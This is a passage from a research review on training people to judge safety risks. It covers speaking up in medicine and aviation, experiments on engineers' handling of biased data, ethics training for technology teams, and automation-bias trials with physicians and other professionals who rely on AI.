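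Some earlier results were better. In 2009 May Pian-Smith and colleagues gave anaesthesia trainees a simulated case, debriefed them on how they had challenged their colleagues, and then gave them a second case. The trainees challenged their superiors more in the second case. But the study had no separate control group, and people who have just discussed their failure to object will expect another chance to do so. In 2020 Róisín O'Donovan and Eilish McAuliffe reviewed 14 attempts to help health workers speak up or feel safe doing so, and found mixed results.

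The anaesthetists' explanations are more useful than the average result. *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* lists the five obstacles they mentioned most often in the debriefs: uncertainty about the issue, stereotypes of others on the team, familiarity with the person, respect for that person's experience, and expected repercussions.

None of these is a shortage of words. Uncertainty belongs to noticing and judging, and a formula can't tell an anaesthetist whether the surgeon is making a mistake or knows something the anaesthetist doesn't. Respect for experience makes the uncertainty worse, because a respected colleague is usually right. Fear of repercussions affects intending, and it may be quite rational. (Interestingly, the anaesthetists also named having a formula as one of the things that helped. People can sincerely value a tool that doesn't measurably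 change what they do.)

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that a test can reach real people. If the engineer objects whenever the chance looks like 20%, four out of five objections will be false alarms. Objecting is still worthwhile if it takes ten minutes and the incident could take up months, but it won't feel worthwhile to somebody who has just been wrong four times in front of the same colleagues. The phrase "I'm concerned" helps the engineer voice an objection, but to decide whether to object, the engineer needs to know that a 20% chance is enough, and the manager needs to agree to that in advance.

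Training only the person who objects leaves out the person who has to listen, and the captain in Portland arguably needed the course more than the flight engineer did. The American surgical programme's briefings invited every team member to raise concerns before the operation began, so a nurse didn't have to interrupt the surgeon during it. CRICO likewise advises leaders to accept the agreed phrases when colleagues use them.

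### How far the comparison with AI work goes

Serious emergencies are too rare at both AI developers and airlines for people to learn from them on the job. An engineer may work for years without having to stop a dangerous run, just as most pilots never lose an engine on take-off. Both therefore have to learn through practice, and repeat it before they forget what they learned.

Teamwork skills also transfer to AI work. In the Philadelphia case, the person who knew what the model had done, the person who could suspend tests and the person responsible for calling the police may well have been different people. Pilots and surgical teams have found ways to share such information quickly, and these methods don't depend on the machine involved.

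Only some AI safety decisions involve the time pressure of an emergency. When outsiders are using a company's models without permission, staff need to act quickly and should know whom to call without searching for a document. But a decision about whether a test may use the live internet can usually wait a day. The pressure there comes from a deadline that people set themselves, so it would be better to practise postponing the test than to run a drill with a countdown clock.

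The procedures carry over less well to AI companies. The right response to an engine failure on take-off changes little, so a pilot can rehearse it for a whole career. But an AI company may replace its models, permissions and monitoring tools several times between annual drills, so staff who have memorised where the stop control is may find that it has moved.

Aviation trainers also know most of the ways an aircraft can fail, because investigators have studied crashes for a century. Even in aviation, though, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a report funded by the US aviation regulator, that advanced aircraft now have too many possible states for checklists to cover. They extend the argument to everyone who works with increasingly autonomous systems. They want pilots to be able to adapt when no procedure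 fits, but acknowledge that this ability is difficult to train and measure.

In the Dutch experiment, varied practice helped with a new version of a known problem but not with an unrelated one. AI trainers can vary the hazards they know about, but they can't yet count on this to prepare people for a kind of failure nobody has seen.

Feedback may be the hardest thing to reproduce. A pilot who adds power at the wrong moment feels the aircraft roll within seconds, and a simulator can imitate this accurately because it is based on measurements of the real aircraft. The engineers in the Philadelphia case got no such signal for 72 days. A trainer can shorten the delay by revealing the consequences at the end of an exercise, but has to decide what they would be. Before July 2026, a reasonable trainer might have decided that the stray form would reach a company's contact inbox, and participants would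 have concluded that stray forms are harmless.

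## Experiments with people who build AI

Researchers at Columbia University gave machine-learning engineers a programming task for which the researchers already knew the right answers, so they could calculate how inaccurately each engineer's work would have assessed people. A trainer who designs an incident exercise, by contrast, has to guess what each choice would lead to.

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 400 engineers to different data, advice and incentives. It didn't test scenario-based training. The advice was a reminder and a short technical guide, both very cheap for an employer to provide. But the researchers judged engineers by the code they wrote, which is closer to conduct than a quiz score.

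### A hazard hidden in the data

Around four-fifths of the engineers were students taking a machine-learning course at a university. The students had 1.2 years of work experience on average, and 31% had worked as software engineers at a household-name company. The researchers also hired 60 freelancers, who had almost four years' experience on average. The task counted towards the students' grades, while the freelancers competed for prizes and bonuses.

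Every engineer had to write an algorithm that predicted people's maths test scores from facts that might appear in a job application. The training data came from an international survey in which adults describe themselves and sit standardised tests. Each algorithm then predicted the scores of 20,000 other people, whose real scores the researchers knew. Together, the algorithms made 8.2 million predictions.

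Chance decided which of four packages an engineer received:

- biased training data and no advice
- representative training data and no advice
- biased data and a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased
- biased data, the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting for an unrepresentative sample

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), the trial's public registration, describes the biased data as a "dataset of convenience" containing people who fit stereotypes about who is good at maths. If most of the women in such a sample did badly on the test, an algorithm trained on it will predict low scores for women in general, including the many women outside the sample who are good at maths.

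The engineer may see no sign of this. Engineers usually check an algorithm by holding back part of the training data and testing how well the algorithm predicts it, but the held-back part leaves out the same people as the rest of the sample.

The researchers looked for bias in two ways. First, they had each algorithm assess pairs of applicants who were identical except for their gender. If an algorithm predicts 270 points for the man and 255 for the woman, gender alone accounts for the 15-point difference. Second, they compared the predictions with people's real scores, because a difference between the predictions for men and women isn't necessarily an error.

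### What a reminder improved

Engineers who received the reminder wrote more accurate algorithms than those who had the same biased data without it. However, the improvement came mainly from a fall in variance and not from a fall in bias. The difference is easiest to see in the standard formula for prediction error:

average squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far predictions miss in the same direction on average. Variance is how widely they scatter around their own average, and noise is the part of people's scores that no algorithm could predict from the data.

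Suppose several engineers' algorithms assess a woman whose real score is 270. Without a reminder, their predictions average 250 and have a standard deviation of 20. Leaving noise aside, the average squared error is 20² + 20² = 800. With a reminder, the average prediction is still 250, but the standard deviation falls to 10 and the error falls to 20² + 10² = 500. The algorithms are more accurate, but they still underestimate her by 20 points on average.

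A likely explanation is that the reminder made engineers more careful in general. They may have run more of the usual checks, which expose an algorithm that fits the quirks of its training data too closely. Fixing that problem reduces scatter, but the same checks can't reveal who is missing from the whole dataset. Engineers learned from the reminder that a hazard might exist, but not which way the data was skewed or how to correct it.

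An employer that measured only accuracy might conclude that the reminder had corrected the bias. A company could make the same mistake with a safety reminder that reduced careless slips, which are easy to count, but did not correct a shared wrong assumption.

Prompts can help more when developers already have a standard remedy. In 2017 and 2018, Alena Naiakshina and colleagues asked computer-science students to write code for storing passwords. None of the students stored the passwords securely unless the instructions asked for security. Freelancers the team later hired for a similar task also needed prompting. A developer who remembers that passwords need protection can look up an accepted method, whereas finding out who is missing from a dataset takes more investigation.

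### A guide that most engineers did not follow

The engineers in the fourth group also learned about methods for correcting a skewed sample. One common method is to give each person in the data a weight:

weight = share of such people in the population ÷ their share in the sample

If women in technical jobs make up 8% of the population but only 2% of the sample, the engineer can count each of them four times. Another method is to create artificial records that resemble the under-represented people. For either method, the engineer first has to work out who is under-represented.

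Engineers who understood the guide reduced the bias in their algorithms. Most engineers didn't follow it, though, and produced worse algorithms than engineers who had received only the reminder. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua had warned in their registration that programmers might misunderstand the techniques, ignore them or apply them incorrectly.

Participants were randomly assigned to receive the guide, but not to understand it. Those who understood it were probably better engineers to begin with, and some of them might have written less biased algorithms anyway. Their results are therefore not enough to conclude that the guide works and that employers only need to get people to use it.

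The poor results of the other engineers are just as hard to interpret. They may have been weaker engineers who would have done badly whatever they were given. Or the guide may have made their work worse, either because it took time they would have spent on ordinary checks or because they tried a correction and got it wrong. Cowgill and colleagues describe the results of the technical guidance as mixed, which seems fair.

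The guide explained a technique but gave engineers no chance to practise it by correcting a trial dataset, seeing how far off they were and trying again, as players of a debiasing game do. A fifth group that practised this way would have let the trial directly compare practice with reading. Another team could still run that test, because the researchers have published a cleaned copy of the survey data.

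The trial falls somewhere between learning and behaviour on Kirkpatrick's scale. The engineers produced working software and had an incentive to do it well, but for most of them it was homework. They also had the advice in front of them as they worked, so the trial didn't test whether they would remember it two months later on a project that nobody had labelled as a bias problem.

The trial has other limitations. The four-page summary gives no effect sizes for the reminder or the guide, so the ranking of the results is clearer than the size of the effects. The researchers planned to hire about 200 freelancers but hired only 60, so the findings come mainly from students. A minor problem is that, according to the registry, the trial began 17 days before it was registered, although the researchers call it preregistered.

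### Effort, attitudes and shared mistakes

Most of the bias came from the data, and engineers with representative data wrote less biased algorithms. About a third of this benefit came from the engineers' own effort. Those with better data worked more hours and responded more strongly to incentives, which the researchers also randomized by varying the pass mark and the extra credit on offer.

This makes sense, because an extra hour's work achieves more with good data. It also suggests that a company can't fully separate motivating its engineers from giving them the means to succeed. A course that urges people to care about bias may achieve little if they go back to working with poor data.

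The researchers gave the engineers a test of implicit bias, which measures how readily people associate men with careers. They found no evidence that engineers with low scores wrote less biased code, or that women or members of minorities did. This doesn't rule out a small difference, but it gives employers another reason not to judge training by changes in attitude, since an engineer with admirable views about women can still train an algorithm on a sample that misrepresents them.

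Diversity helped in a different way. Two men's algorithms tended to make the same errors, while a man's and a woman's were more independent. If two sets of predictions are equally good, the variance of their average is:

variance of the average = variance of one × (1 + ρ) ÷ 2

Here ρ is the correlation between the two algorithms' errors. Averaging halves the variance if the errors are uncorrelated, but reduces it by only 10% if ρ is 0.8. It can't remove a bias that both algorithms share. A company could apply this to safety reviews by choosing a second reviewer who tends to make different mistakes from the first, perhaps someone from another team or profession. That might help more than sending both reviewers on the same course.

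### An instruction to consider a code of ethics

Companies often respond to ethical failures by publishing principles and telling staff to follow them. In 2018, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested a version of this approach, using the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society. They gave 11 vignettes about ethical decisions in software development to 63 software-engineering students and 105 professional developers. They told some participants to consider the code and compared their answers with those of a control group.

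The instruction had no observable effect. The experiment tested learning, Kirkpatrick's second level, and the test was easy because participants knew they were making ethical decisions and had nothing to lose by choosing well. If the code didn't change their answers on paper, it is unlikely to change what they do under a deadline.

The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. A trial with 168 people in two equal groups has about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.43 on a single score. But the result fits what Katsarov and colleagues found in research ethics, where applying guidelines taught people more facts without improving their judgement. Many developers probably already agree with everything in the code, but agreeing that one should avoid harm doesn't help much with deciding whether a particular feature will cause it.

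### Scenarios for technology teams

People given reminders, guides or codes still have to work out what the advice means in their own jobs. Several methods try to help with this by giving participants a situation they can recognise. In *Data Ethics Emergency Drill* (2024), Hanschke, Rees and colleagues staged fictional emergencies for data-science teams. In Judgment Call, a game that Stephanie Ballard and colleagues at Microsoft described in 2019, product teams imagine how different people would review their technology. Google has run "moral imagination" workshops, which Benjamin Lange and colleagues described in 2023, to help teams think through the ethical consequences of what they build.

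Two further methods use language models. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (RAI stands for "responsible AI"), used them to generate stories about how a practitioner's own system might hurt someone. Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics Training Agents*, had language models join groups of students in a role-play.

| Method | Participants | Comparison group | Outcome | Kirkpatrick level |
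|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored harm stories | 29 practitioners | Others who read ordinary stories, assigned at random | Time spent, harms identified | Learning |
| Data Ethics Emergency Drill | 16 people from two UK companies | None | Questionnaires, then 7 interviews after 9 to 15 months | Reaction, self-reported behaviour |
| Judgment Call | Professionals at two industry workshops | None | Concerns raised in the game | Reaction, some learning |
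| Moral imagination workshops | Google teams at more than 50 workshops | None | Descriptions of the method and its benefits | Reaction at most |
| Role-play with language models | 45 students | None | Self-ratings before and after | Reaction, self-reported learning |

Only the harm stories were tested in a randomised comparison, and none of the outcomes directly measures what people later did at work. Google and Microsoft both train large AI models, so their methods are the most relevant to frontier developers, but neither company's account compares participating teams with similar teams that didn't take part.

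### Stories for engineers who think it does not concern them

People who volunteer for a study of AI ethics tend to care about it already, so Nahar and colleagues were more interested in people who wouldn't volunteer. They spent about 22 hours observing a technology organisation, where they saw how data scientists used the templates and training modules it had written for responsible AI. One data scientist filled in only the parts of a design template that helped with the task at hand, and skipped the sections on fairness. Another team completed the templates after the work was done, to show clients that it had complied.

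The researchers suspected that people who build AI had become numb to familiar news stories about problems such as biased hiring software, which seemed bad but unrelated to their own products. So they built a system that writes stories on request. Each story had to be concrete, severe, surprising and relevant to the reader's own project, and the stories had to differ from one another.

In one example, software that schedules lift repairs gives low priority to a rarely used lift, but this is the accessible lift that one employee depends on. It becomes unreliable and eventually breaks down, trapping him inside for hours. The harm is hard to foresee because the software did what its designers wanted, which was to keep the busiest lifts running.

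The researchers wanted participants who weren't already keen on responsible AI, so they advertised a study about evaluating machine-learning systems, without stressing ethics. They asked 291 respondents how useful they found various kinds of evaluation and screened out many of the responsible-AI enthusiasts. The analysis covered 29 practitioners, who each looked for possible harms in a project of their own, first without any stories. They then did a second, similar task with either two tailored stories or two ordinary ones of about the same length, assigned at random.

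| Average in the second task | Ordinary stories | Tailored stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms identified | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm | 0.31 | 1.38 |

The tailored stories doubled the time people spent. (In their introduction, Nahar and colleagues report a tenfold increase, which may refer to the extra time compared with each person's first task.) The difference in harms identified works out to a large effect, with a *d* of about 1, but the true effect could be much smaller because there were so few participants.

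The finding about categories is more interesting than the one about time. People who read ordinary stories mostly identified kinds of harm they had already thought of, while those who read tailored stories usually added at least one new kind. This is an improvement in noticing, the part of safety judgement that is hardest to train through case discussions. Participants were also considering their own projects, so they had to generalize the lesson less than students who discuss a famous disaster.

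However, a longer list of harms isn't necessarily better. The researchers counted and categorised the harms but didn't measure how likely each one was. Someone who has just read about a man trapped in a lift may list every dramatic accident that comes to mind. A language model rated 89% of the tailored stories as relevant, compared with 98% of the ordinary ones, and the researchers found some of the tailored stories overly dramatic. A company that used such stories would want to check whether its engineers also started raising more false alarms.

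The severity of the stories could also lead engineers to overlook less dramatic harms, such as an invented tip in a police department's spam folder. Seo and colleagues cite criticism that ethics teaching relies too much on rare, extreme disasters, which makes ethics look like an occasional emergency unrelated to ordinary design work. Tailored stories partly avoid this because they begin with an ordinary product decision, such as ranking lifts by use, but the problem may remain if every story ends in a scandal.

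Participants also thought aloud while a researcher listened, which probably made them more thorough than they would be alone. Two months later, Nahar and colleagues asked them whether they had changed anything in their projects or discussed responsible AI with coworkers. The researchers acknowledge that such a survey can't establish lasting effects. It also relies on self-reports, and people who enjoyed the study may overstate how much it changed them.

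### An emergency in an online meeting

The Data Ethics Emergency Drill also uses a tailored scenario, but involves the whole team. One to three team members first help a researcher invent a plausible emergency. Other members then join an online meeting, where they play themselves and respond as the problem gets worse. One participant is a "mole" who knows the scenario, keeps in touch with the researcher and fills in missing details.

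The real scenarios are commercially sensitive, so Hanschke and colleagues give an invented example about a company that uses speech recognition in customer calls. Three emails arrive over the course of an hour:

1. Customer relations reports more complaints from immigrants since the system was introduced and asks the team to investigate.
2. The team's manager reveals that the training data contains no non-native speakers and wants a presentation on possible solutions.
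3. The chief executive forwards a critical post by a well-known researcher, whose father struggled with the service, and asks for help with a public reply.

The first email mainly tests whether the team can diagnose the problem. The later ones test whether the team can choose a remedy and explain itself to outsiders, as the pressure shifts from the customers' difficulties to the company's reputation. A good facilitator would notice if the team stopped discussing the customers after the third email.

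Despite its name, this is closer to a tabletop exercise than to a drill as defined earlier. Participants receive emails in their real inboxes, but they only describe what they would do and don't actually retrain a model or switch anything off.

The researchers ran three sessions and changed the method after each. In the first, the discussion missed some of the intended lessons, and participants were vague about what they had learned. The researchers then added written questions for participants to answer afterwards, such as what they would do first on leaving the meeting. They also had a colleague from the business side present the problem in the second session. Both changes seemed to help, but with four to six participants a session, it's hard to tell whether the improvement came from the new method or from having different participants.

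Nine to 15 months later, the researchers interviewed seven participants and concluded that practitioners can apply lessons from the role-play to real situations. The researchers sensibly used an interviewer who hadn't worked on the study and asked about specific actions the team had agreed to take. These interviews are better evidence than participants' enthusiasm on the day, but seven people's accounts of their own behaviour can't show how often they used the lessons, or whether the team would have made the same changes without the exercise.

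The teams had also joined because they wanted to explore responsible AI, and their managers supported the time away from work. The data scientists who skipped the fairness sections of a template might respond differently. A company could combine the two methods, first using a tailored story to persuade a reluctant team that it has a problem, then holding a meeting like this one so the team can practise dealing with it.

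### Whether a game can change the product

Judgment Call is easier to set up because it doesn't need a custom emergency scenario. Players first list the people a technology might affect, including those it might exclude. Each player then receives a stakeholder, an ethical value and an attitude, and writes a review of the product from that point of view. The group picks out recurring problems and proposes solutions.

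In a game described by Ballard and colleagues in 2019, an engineer might have to write an angry review about privacy as a bystander who never agreed to appear in a smart-glasses recording. This makes it harder to think only about paying customers. They reported that the game helped participants in two industry workshops consider other perspectives and identify ethical concerns. But players are supposed to raise concerns in this game, so the results don't show that they would have raised any unprompted.

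David Widder and colleagues had three corporate teams and one activist team play a game about AI ethics, and compared the conversation with the teams' usual discussions at work. According to Nahar and colleagues, Widder's team concluded that a game's hypothetical setting is unlikely to lead to real-world change. People can criticise an imaginary product freely because their criticism won't delay a real launch.

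Widder and colleagues saw a different benefit in games, which could help people find colleagues who share their concerns. This would help with escalation, because an engineer who knows that two others have the same worry is in a stronger position than one who suspects that everybody else is comfortable. A test of individual judgement would not measure this benefit, so researchers who gave players only a quiz could miss the main advantage of playing with real colleagues.

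Google's workshops try to connect the discussion to a team's actual work. Lange and colleagues present them as a complement to the company's principles and formal reviews. The company has held more than 50, which shows that a large developer can fit such sessions into working life, but that count measures only attendance. A stronger test would invite teams in random order and have independent reviewers compare the designs of teams that had taken part with those of teams still waiting.

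### Role-play with language models

Role-play is expensive because it needs a facilitator, and facilitators vary in skill. Seo and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, adapted Judgment Call so that a language model runs the session. Three more models play students with different ethical outlooks. One emphasises care for people who might be left out, another duties and worst cases, and the third practical solutions.

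The 45 participants were science and engineering undergraduates in groups of three. For about an hour, each group discussed a contact lens that records what its wearer sees, an idea from the television series *Black Mirror*. Before and after the discussion, they rated their agreement with statements such as "I am aware that product design can unintentionally disadvantage certain groups".

Their ratings rose by *d* = 1.43 for awareness of ethical issues and 1.28 for reasoning about consequences. These effects aren't comparable with those in research on ethics courses, almost all of which are much smaller. Each student's later rating was compared only with their own earlier one, and no comparison group discussed the lens without the models or spent the hour on something else. When researchers compare people with themselves, they also often divide the average change by the spread of the changes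 rather than the spread of the scores, which can make *d* larger.

More importantly, the students rated themselves. Someone who has just spent an hour on ethical issues will report being more aware of them. A student can sincerely agree with "I can identify possible downstream consequences of technology decisions" and still miss the most important one. It would have been easy to have students look for problems in one new product before the session and another after it, and have someone who didn't know which came first score the problems they found.

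The interviews show more clearly what the models contributed. One student, when asked whom the lens might affect, first wrote that it was everyone indirectly affected, then understood the question better when a model suggested a pedestrian walking down the street. Another kept wondering whether the model that spoke for marginalised people would be satisfied with a proposed solution. If that habit outlasted the session, it would be a real improvement in noticing, much like asking who receives the text that a model types into a web form.

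But the students rated their human peers above all three models for contribution, diversity of ideas and influence on the discussion. They complained that the models agreed too readily and seldom gave reasons for their ideas. The models ran on GPT-4o, released in 2024, so newer ones might argue better, especially if told to disagree.

Some students found it easier to be frank with a model because they didn't have to worry about hurting its feelings. That could help a nervous engineer rehearse an objection before raising it with a manager, but it also makes the rehearsal less realistic. The anaesthetists in Boston hesitated to challenge colleagues whose experience they respected and whose reactions they feared. A polite model that accepts every point gives people no practice at defending an objection.

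## Experiments with people who rely on AI at work

A doctor or consultant who uses AI has to judge its output many times a day, usually while thinking about something else. Accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one can harm a patient or client. Automation bias, or trusting the machine over the evidence, leads to two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, someone follows bad advice, as when a lawyer files a citation that a chatbot invented. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm, as when a nurse doesn't look at a patient because the monitor is silent.

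The usual remedy is a course on what AI can and can't do.

### Trained physicians who received wrong advice

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) in Pakistan, and colleagues tested physicians who had all taken such a course. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the output critically. That is much more training than most companies are likely to offer under the AI Act's literacy duty.

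In the summer of 2025, 44 of these physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual references. The physicians were randomly assigned to receive either unaltered recommendations or recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes the scoring. For each case, physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored each part without knowing which advice the physician had seen, so a physician who chose the wrong diagnosis could still earn points for sensible next steps.

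Physicians who received unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those who received flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Accuracy on the most likely diagnosis alone was 90.5% with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages understate the harm from a bad recommendation, because both groups had sound advice on three of the cases. If the groups did equally well on those, the whole loss came from the other three, at about 28 points each. Some physicians may also never have seen the errors, since only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

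Both groups in the trial had access to ChatGPT, so the 14-point fall is the difference between physicians given good advice and those given partly bad advice. It does not show whether the bad advice was worse than none. In *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, the summary of a talk, Qazi describes the fall as "relative to unassisted physicians", but the trial had no such group.

Another trial did compare diagnoses made with and without an AI model's predictions, using 457 clinicians, according to McKnight's Senior Living, an American trade publication. The clinicians were 73.0% accurate on their own. Their accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points with a standard model and fell by 11.3 points with a systematically biased one. At least with this kind of tool, bad advice can therefore lead to less accurate diagnoses than no advice.

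The Pakistani trial also can't tell an employer what the 20 hours of training achieved, because everyone took the course. To find out, researchers would need untrained physicians with both kinds of advice, and could then calculate:

protection from training = fall in score among the untrained − fall in score among the trained

The trial measured only the loss among trained physicians, which was 14 points. If untrained physicians would have lost 30 points, the course more than halved the loss, but if they would also have lost 14, it gave no protection. The result is good evidence that trained people can still show automation bias, but not that training is useless.

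### Access to a model is not training

The same team's earlier trial, reported in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, tested the effect of access to a language model, although people sometimes describe it as a success for AI training. All 58 physicians had again taken a course. Half could use the model as well as conventional resources, and the others had conventional resources only. Those with the model scored an average of 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points. Both groups took about ten minutes a case.

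Both groups had the training, so it can't explain the 27.5-point difference between them, although Qazi's talk summary credits the difference to "a structured AI literacy intervention". According to its registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, the trial was meant to test whether doctors who already knew how to use language models would reason better with access to one.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar trial with American physicians who hadn't taken a comparable course. Access to a model didn't significantly improve their reasoning. They scored 76% with it and 74% without. The Pakistani physicians may have gained more because they knew how to use the tool, but they also had far more room to improve, because they started at 43%. The trials also took place in different health systems. Neither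 trial randomly assigned physicians to training or no training, which would settle whether training explains the difference.

The language model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the Pakistani physicians using it. Some physicians may have written less complete answers than the model, but others probably ignored correct advice. But LUMS reports that physicians outperformed the model in 31% of cases, which Qazi attributes to warning signs and details of the patient's situation that the model seems to have missed. A good course would help physicians recognise those cases and trust the model more in the rest.

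### Consultants with an overview of the tool

Evidence from other professions is thinner, but one large experiment included the groups that the physician trials lacked. In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to use it.

The researchers designed one task to be more than GPT-4 could do reliably. Consultants read interview comments and financial data, then wrote a memo with a recommendation and the reasons for it. MIT Sloan reports that, compared with consultants who had no AI, those with GPT-4 performed 13 percentage points worse and those with GPT-4 and the overview performed 24 points worse. Dell'Acqua's explanation is that people would "switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends".

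The overview didn't protect the consultants, and it may have made them perform worse. Teaching people to get more out of a tool can also make them keener to use it, including on tasks where it fails. Some of the 11-point difference between the two AI groups could be chance, but employers whose AI courses consist mostly of prompt-writing tips should take it seriously.

However, like the guide in the Columbia trial, the overview came without practice at catching errors, so we can't tell from the experiment how well scenario-based training would have worked.

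### Practice with a machine that fails

People who are good at their jobs are also prone to automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

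The radiologists had plenty of experience with mammograms but no experience of this system failing. Psychologists in Berlin have used a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system to study what happens when people do experience an automated aid failing. The aid monitors the system for faults, raises an alarm when something breaks, and gives a diagnosis such as a leaking valve. Before ordering a repair, the operator can check the diagnosis by clicking on gauges, each of which shows its reading for ten seconds. The computer records every click, so the researchers can measure how much people check without asking them.

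In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey used this simulation with 24 people. Everyone heard that the aid might fail, but only some got wrong diagnoses from it during practice. In the test, that group checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been warned, but still didn't check everything they needed to. About a fifth of all participants went on to accept a wrong diagnosis.

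In a companion experiment, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey again warned all participants that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. One group also practised with a different failure, in which the aid twice gave no alert when something had broken. In the test that followed, participants faced two more missed faults and then a false diagnosis.

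| Mistake in the test | Warning only | Warning and practice |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first silent failure | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second silent failure | 22% | 18% |
| Accepted the false diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

At the first silent failure, the warning did little to help people who had never seen the aid fail. By the second, they had nearly caught up with those who had seen it fail, presumably because they had learned from the first failure what they hadn't learned from the warning. The analysis included only 23 people, so the percentages are imprecise, but the gap at the first failure is too large to attribute to chance.

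Less encouragingly, the last row shows that people who had learned to watch for silent failures were no better at rejecting a false diagnosis. Similarly, in the experiment with Hüper, practice with false diagnoses didn't make people watch the gauges more closely between alarms. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of each of the machine's main functions. In a law firm, practice at spotting invented cases might not lead people to check whether a real case supports the argument, or whether the chatbot has left out an important one.

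A larger experiment tested whether the benefit of seeing an automated aid fail once lasts after the aid starts working again. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) randomly assigned 88 engineering students to use an aid that either gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session or worked correctly from the start. The aid then gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row before giving a wrong one at the end. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen an early failure accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had.

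The early failure also sharply reduced students' trust in the aid, which took roughly 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But they kept checking, and looked at 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% among students who hadn't seen a failure. This is close to ideal for an employer, because the students regained confidence in a useful tool without becoming careless. The session lasted only a couple of hours, though, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the habit would survive six months of correct answers.

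Checking doesn't always help either. Five of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it. When the researchers stopped the simulation and asked these five what they had seen, four couldn't report it correctly. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, although the gauge had shown one that was much too low. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". A company that audits whether staff opened the source document would not detect this problem.

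These results appear to contradict *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a well-known 2010 review that Manzey wrote with Raja Parasuraman, which concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The experiments fit that conclusion if "prevented" means eliminated, since some people accepted wrong advice even after seeing the aid fail. But a fall from nine people in 44 to two would be valuable in a hospital, so the review's wording is too pessimistic for an employer who wants fewer errors but doesn't expect to eliminate them.

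Medical schools have started to combine teaching about AI with practice using it. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI (2026)* describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked with a chatbot in a web application built for the exercise.

### Cues on the screen

An employer can also put the warning next to the advice, so that staff don't have to remember it. Qazi's team tested this with 72 AI-trained physicians in a trial reported in 2026 in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. According to the trial's listing on DecenTrialz, participants needed at least ten hours of training on a language model, including hands-on practice evaluating its output. They diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had again planted serious errors in the advice for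 three of the cases.

Half the physicians saw the advice alone. The others also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, included to give them a realistic idea of how often to expect errors. The second was a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light for the specific case. The researchers calculated the rating by averaging the assessments of three language models from different families.

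Physicians given the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit could therefore be trivial or very large, but it came on top of training that everyone already had. As a rough guess, cues recover about half of the 14 points lost in the earlier trial, though the two trials used different models and different physicians.

The trial didn't compare cues with instruction, since every group received training. Cues have an obvious practical advantage because they can identify which cases are doubtful. A lecture can teach physicians that a model is wrong one time in ten, but not which patients it is wrong about.

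But a physician who responds to a red light hasn't necessarily exercised better judgement, and may just have switched from trusting one model to trusting three others. This works as long as the other models catch the error. If all four make the same error, the light turns green beside a wrong diagnosis, and a physician who relies on the light has less reason than before to look for the mistake. Training still has to cover that case, and could do so with scenarios in which the green light is misleading.

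Other kinds of on-screen information have had mixed results. Slides by human-factors researchers, published by the US National Academies, cite a review of 15 studies of "automation transparency", or showing operators what the automation is doing. Transparency made automation failures less damaging in 12 of the studies and more damaging in none. But in the trial of 457 clinicians, the biased model cut accuracy by 9.1 points with explanations and 11.3 points without them, which wasn't a significant difference.

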